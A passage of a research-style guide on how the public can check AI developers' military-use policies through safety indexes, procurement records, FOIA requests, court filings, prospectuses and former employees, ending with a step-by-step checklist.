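The AI Safety Index is the only one of the four with an indicator specifically for military use, which it added in July 2026. But its seven expert reviewers grade that indicator only as part of "Current Harms", which also covers subjects such as privacy and watermarking, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each subject. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of xAI's F is due to its Pentagon contracts and how much is due to the sexualised images that Grok had produced.

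Anthropic got the best grade in this category, a B-, even though reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements" and cited a reported but unconfirmed link to the bombing of the Iranian girls' school. A B- is therefore weak evidence that a company kept its limits on military use.

The index's timelines of each company's military deals are more useful than its grades. They also cover companies that a list of broken promises would mostly miss, because those companies make few promises. One is the French developer Mistral, which earns 10 to 15 percent of its revenue from defence. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that choices about how customers deploy its models "are not our business".

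The timelines have weaknesses too. The institute relied mainly on public sources up to 3 June 2026 and could not verify companies' claims. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, which had sections on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices but none on military sales. The index dates xAI's latest safety framework to August 2025, but xAI revised it that December. The institute also has its own position on autonomous weapons, having organised the 2018 pledge against them, but outside experts did the grading.

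Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives developers points for disclosing their five largest government contracts, the uses they prohibit and how often they enforce their rules. This information is useful, but a company could gain a point by publishing a list of weapons contracts. The average score fell partly because the indicators became stricter. A clearer sign of growing secrecy is that only 30 percent of the companies contacted for the index agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent in 2024.

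Watchtower's staff also check whether companies follow their policies, which text comparison alone cannot show. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods.

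OpenAI had not edited the framework, so an automated monitor would have detected no change. It would be much harder to do the same for military use, because a company announces a new model but an army doesn't disclose what it asks a model on a classified network.

### Procurement databases and records requests

The US government publishes much of its contract spending on USAspending.gov, and commercial databases such as HigherGov make similar records easier to search. The entries can show that a developer has a military customer, when the contract began and how much money the agency has committed, but they rarely include the terms. The databases also omit classified contracts, and the Pentagon's entries generally appear after a 90-day delay.

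Large contracts can hide individual purchases. In March 2026 the US Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $20 billion that replaces more than 120 separate procurement actions, according to Privacy International's *Investigating dual-use technology*. OpenAI and Meta have both worked with Anduril. If Anduril put an OpenAI or Meta model into a product the Army bought under this contract, the public procurement record might name only Anduril.

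The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a contract from a federal agency, but it does not apply to the company. Agencies are supposed to respond within 20 working days, but requesters often have to sue. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's 2025 agreements and published its findings 14 months after the Pentagon announced the agreements. Agencies can also black out classified information and a supplier's commercial secrets. A redacted page may still be useful if a heading is visible, because the heading shows what the parties discussed even when the agreed terms are blacked out.

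### Court declarations

Court declarations are stronger evidence than press statements because people who lie in them risk prosecution. But outsiders have to wait for a suitable lawsuit, which may be about an unrelated subject. The Pentagon's sworn statement about Grok came from a case about air pollution, so someone searching court records only for disputes over weapons would have missed it.

Each side in court also discloses what helps its case. Anthropic told the courts that it could not see how the military used Claude, but it had no reason to emphasise that it therefore could not check whether the military followed its two bans.

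### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business and any major lawsuits. Investors can sue if the prospectus misstates or omits something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would consider important. Anthropic had told a court that the government's measures might cost it billions of dollars, so it could hardly treat its dispute with the Pentagon as immaterial when it prepared its 2026 prospectus.

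In *Anthropic's prospectus*, Overton (2026) examined the company's prospectus on behalf of Action on Armed Violence, a London charity that studies the harm weapons do. He concluded that the prospectus shows the limits of AI safeguards and human oversight, and that these limits raise troubling questions about modern warfare.

The risk factors section of a developer's prospectus, which lists what could go wrong, is a good place to find out how far the company trusts its own safeguards. The company wants them to sound dependable in its publicity, but if it hides a known weakness from investors, they may sue when the safeguard fails.

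Companies list many risks in their securities filings partly to protect themselves, so a warning that customers might misuse a model is not evidence that an army has done so. Securities law is meant to protect investors, so it does not require a developer to name its military customers or say how they use its models unless those facts matter to the business as a whole. A $200 million contract is probably too small for a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet, to have to disclose. The rules also forbid companies to include classified information.

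Filings become more useful over time because listed companies must also publish quarterly and annual reports. Readers can compare the risk factors from year to year, as they would versions of a usage policy. They can also check whether the company describes its control over military users to investors in the same way as it did in court.

### Former employees

Employees can sometimes explain why a company chose its wording. Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, and colleagues often asked her to comment on military usage policies. Shoker writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that leading developers' policies are vague and change often, which lets executives keep their options open. Comparing the published texts could show that they are vague, but not that the vagueness was deliberate.

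Shoker left in June 2025 and drew only on public reporting, so her account is better evidence of how companies write policies than of any contract signed since. Current staff may know little more about those contracts. Google's researchers learned of the April 2026 agreement from the news. Companies can also discourage people from speaking. The Future of Life Institute rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonably well but finds that Meta undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

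### What can change without a visible edit

A developer and the Pentagon can amend a classified contract without changing anything on the developer's website. The usual methods would not reveal the amendment, so the public would probably learn of it only through a leak or a lawsuit.

Resale causes a similar problem. OpenAI requires approval for platforms that give other people direct access to its models, but using a model for some of an application's features does not by itself require that approval. A contractor's planning software might belong to the second group. OpenAI would still have to approve the national security use, but its public policy does not show whether it had. The problem extends beyond the United States. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, lists secrecy and reliance on private contractors among the concerns about British military AI.

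A company can also change how it interprets a rule. On 12 February 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that anyone using its open-source models in the Pentagon's drone swarm trial would have to follow its usage policy. As Shoker points out, the policy forbids software that turns speech into commands for armed drones if that software counts as part of a weapon, but allows it if OpenAI considers the software separately from the drones. OpenAI could switch from one reading to the other without changing the policy's text.

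The Pentagon writes its own rules on autonomous weapons, as Astral Codex Ten notes, so anyone checking an "all lawful use" contract also has to follow revisions of Directive 3000.09.

Sometimes the developer does not know how its model was used either. Journalists asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision.

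### Checking one company

A reader with a few hours could check a company as follows:

1. Choose the contract or sale to examine. Find archived copies of the company's principles, usage policy and safety framework from shortly before it, and include any help pages about exceptions. Open collapsed lists and save the full text.
2. Compare those copies with the current versions. Search both for "military", "weapon", "surveillance", "national security" and "exception", then check whether the company's changelog mentions the differences.
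3. Search company announcements and USAspending.gov for military contracts. Include contractors that resell the company's models, such as Palantir.
4. Search court records and securities filings for the names of the models as well as the company. Grok and Claude both appear in cases that a search for "autonomous weapons" might miss.
5. Look for accounts by former employees and for leaked terms. Note whether each source saw the contract, and whether the company has denied the account or merely declined to comment.
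6. Ask the company in writing whether any military customer is exempt from its published rules, and whether those rules apply to models sold through contractors.
7. Record the result for the text and for the practice separately. If nothing shows how the military uses the model, write "unknown" for the practice, even if the text has not changed.
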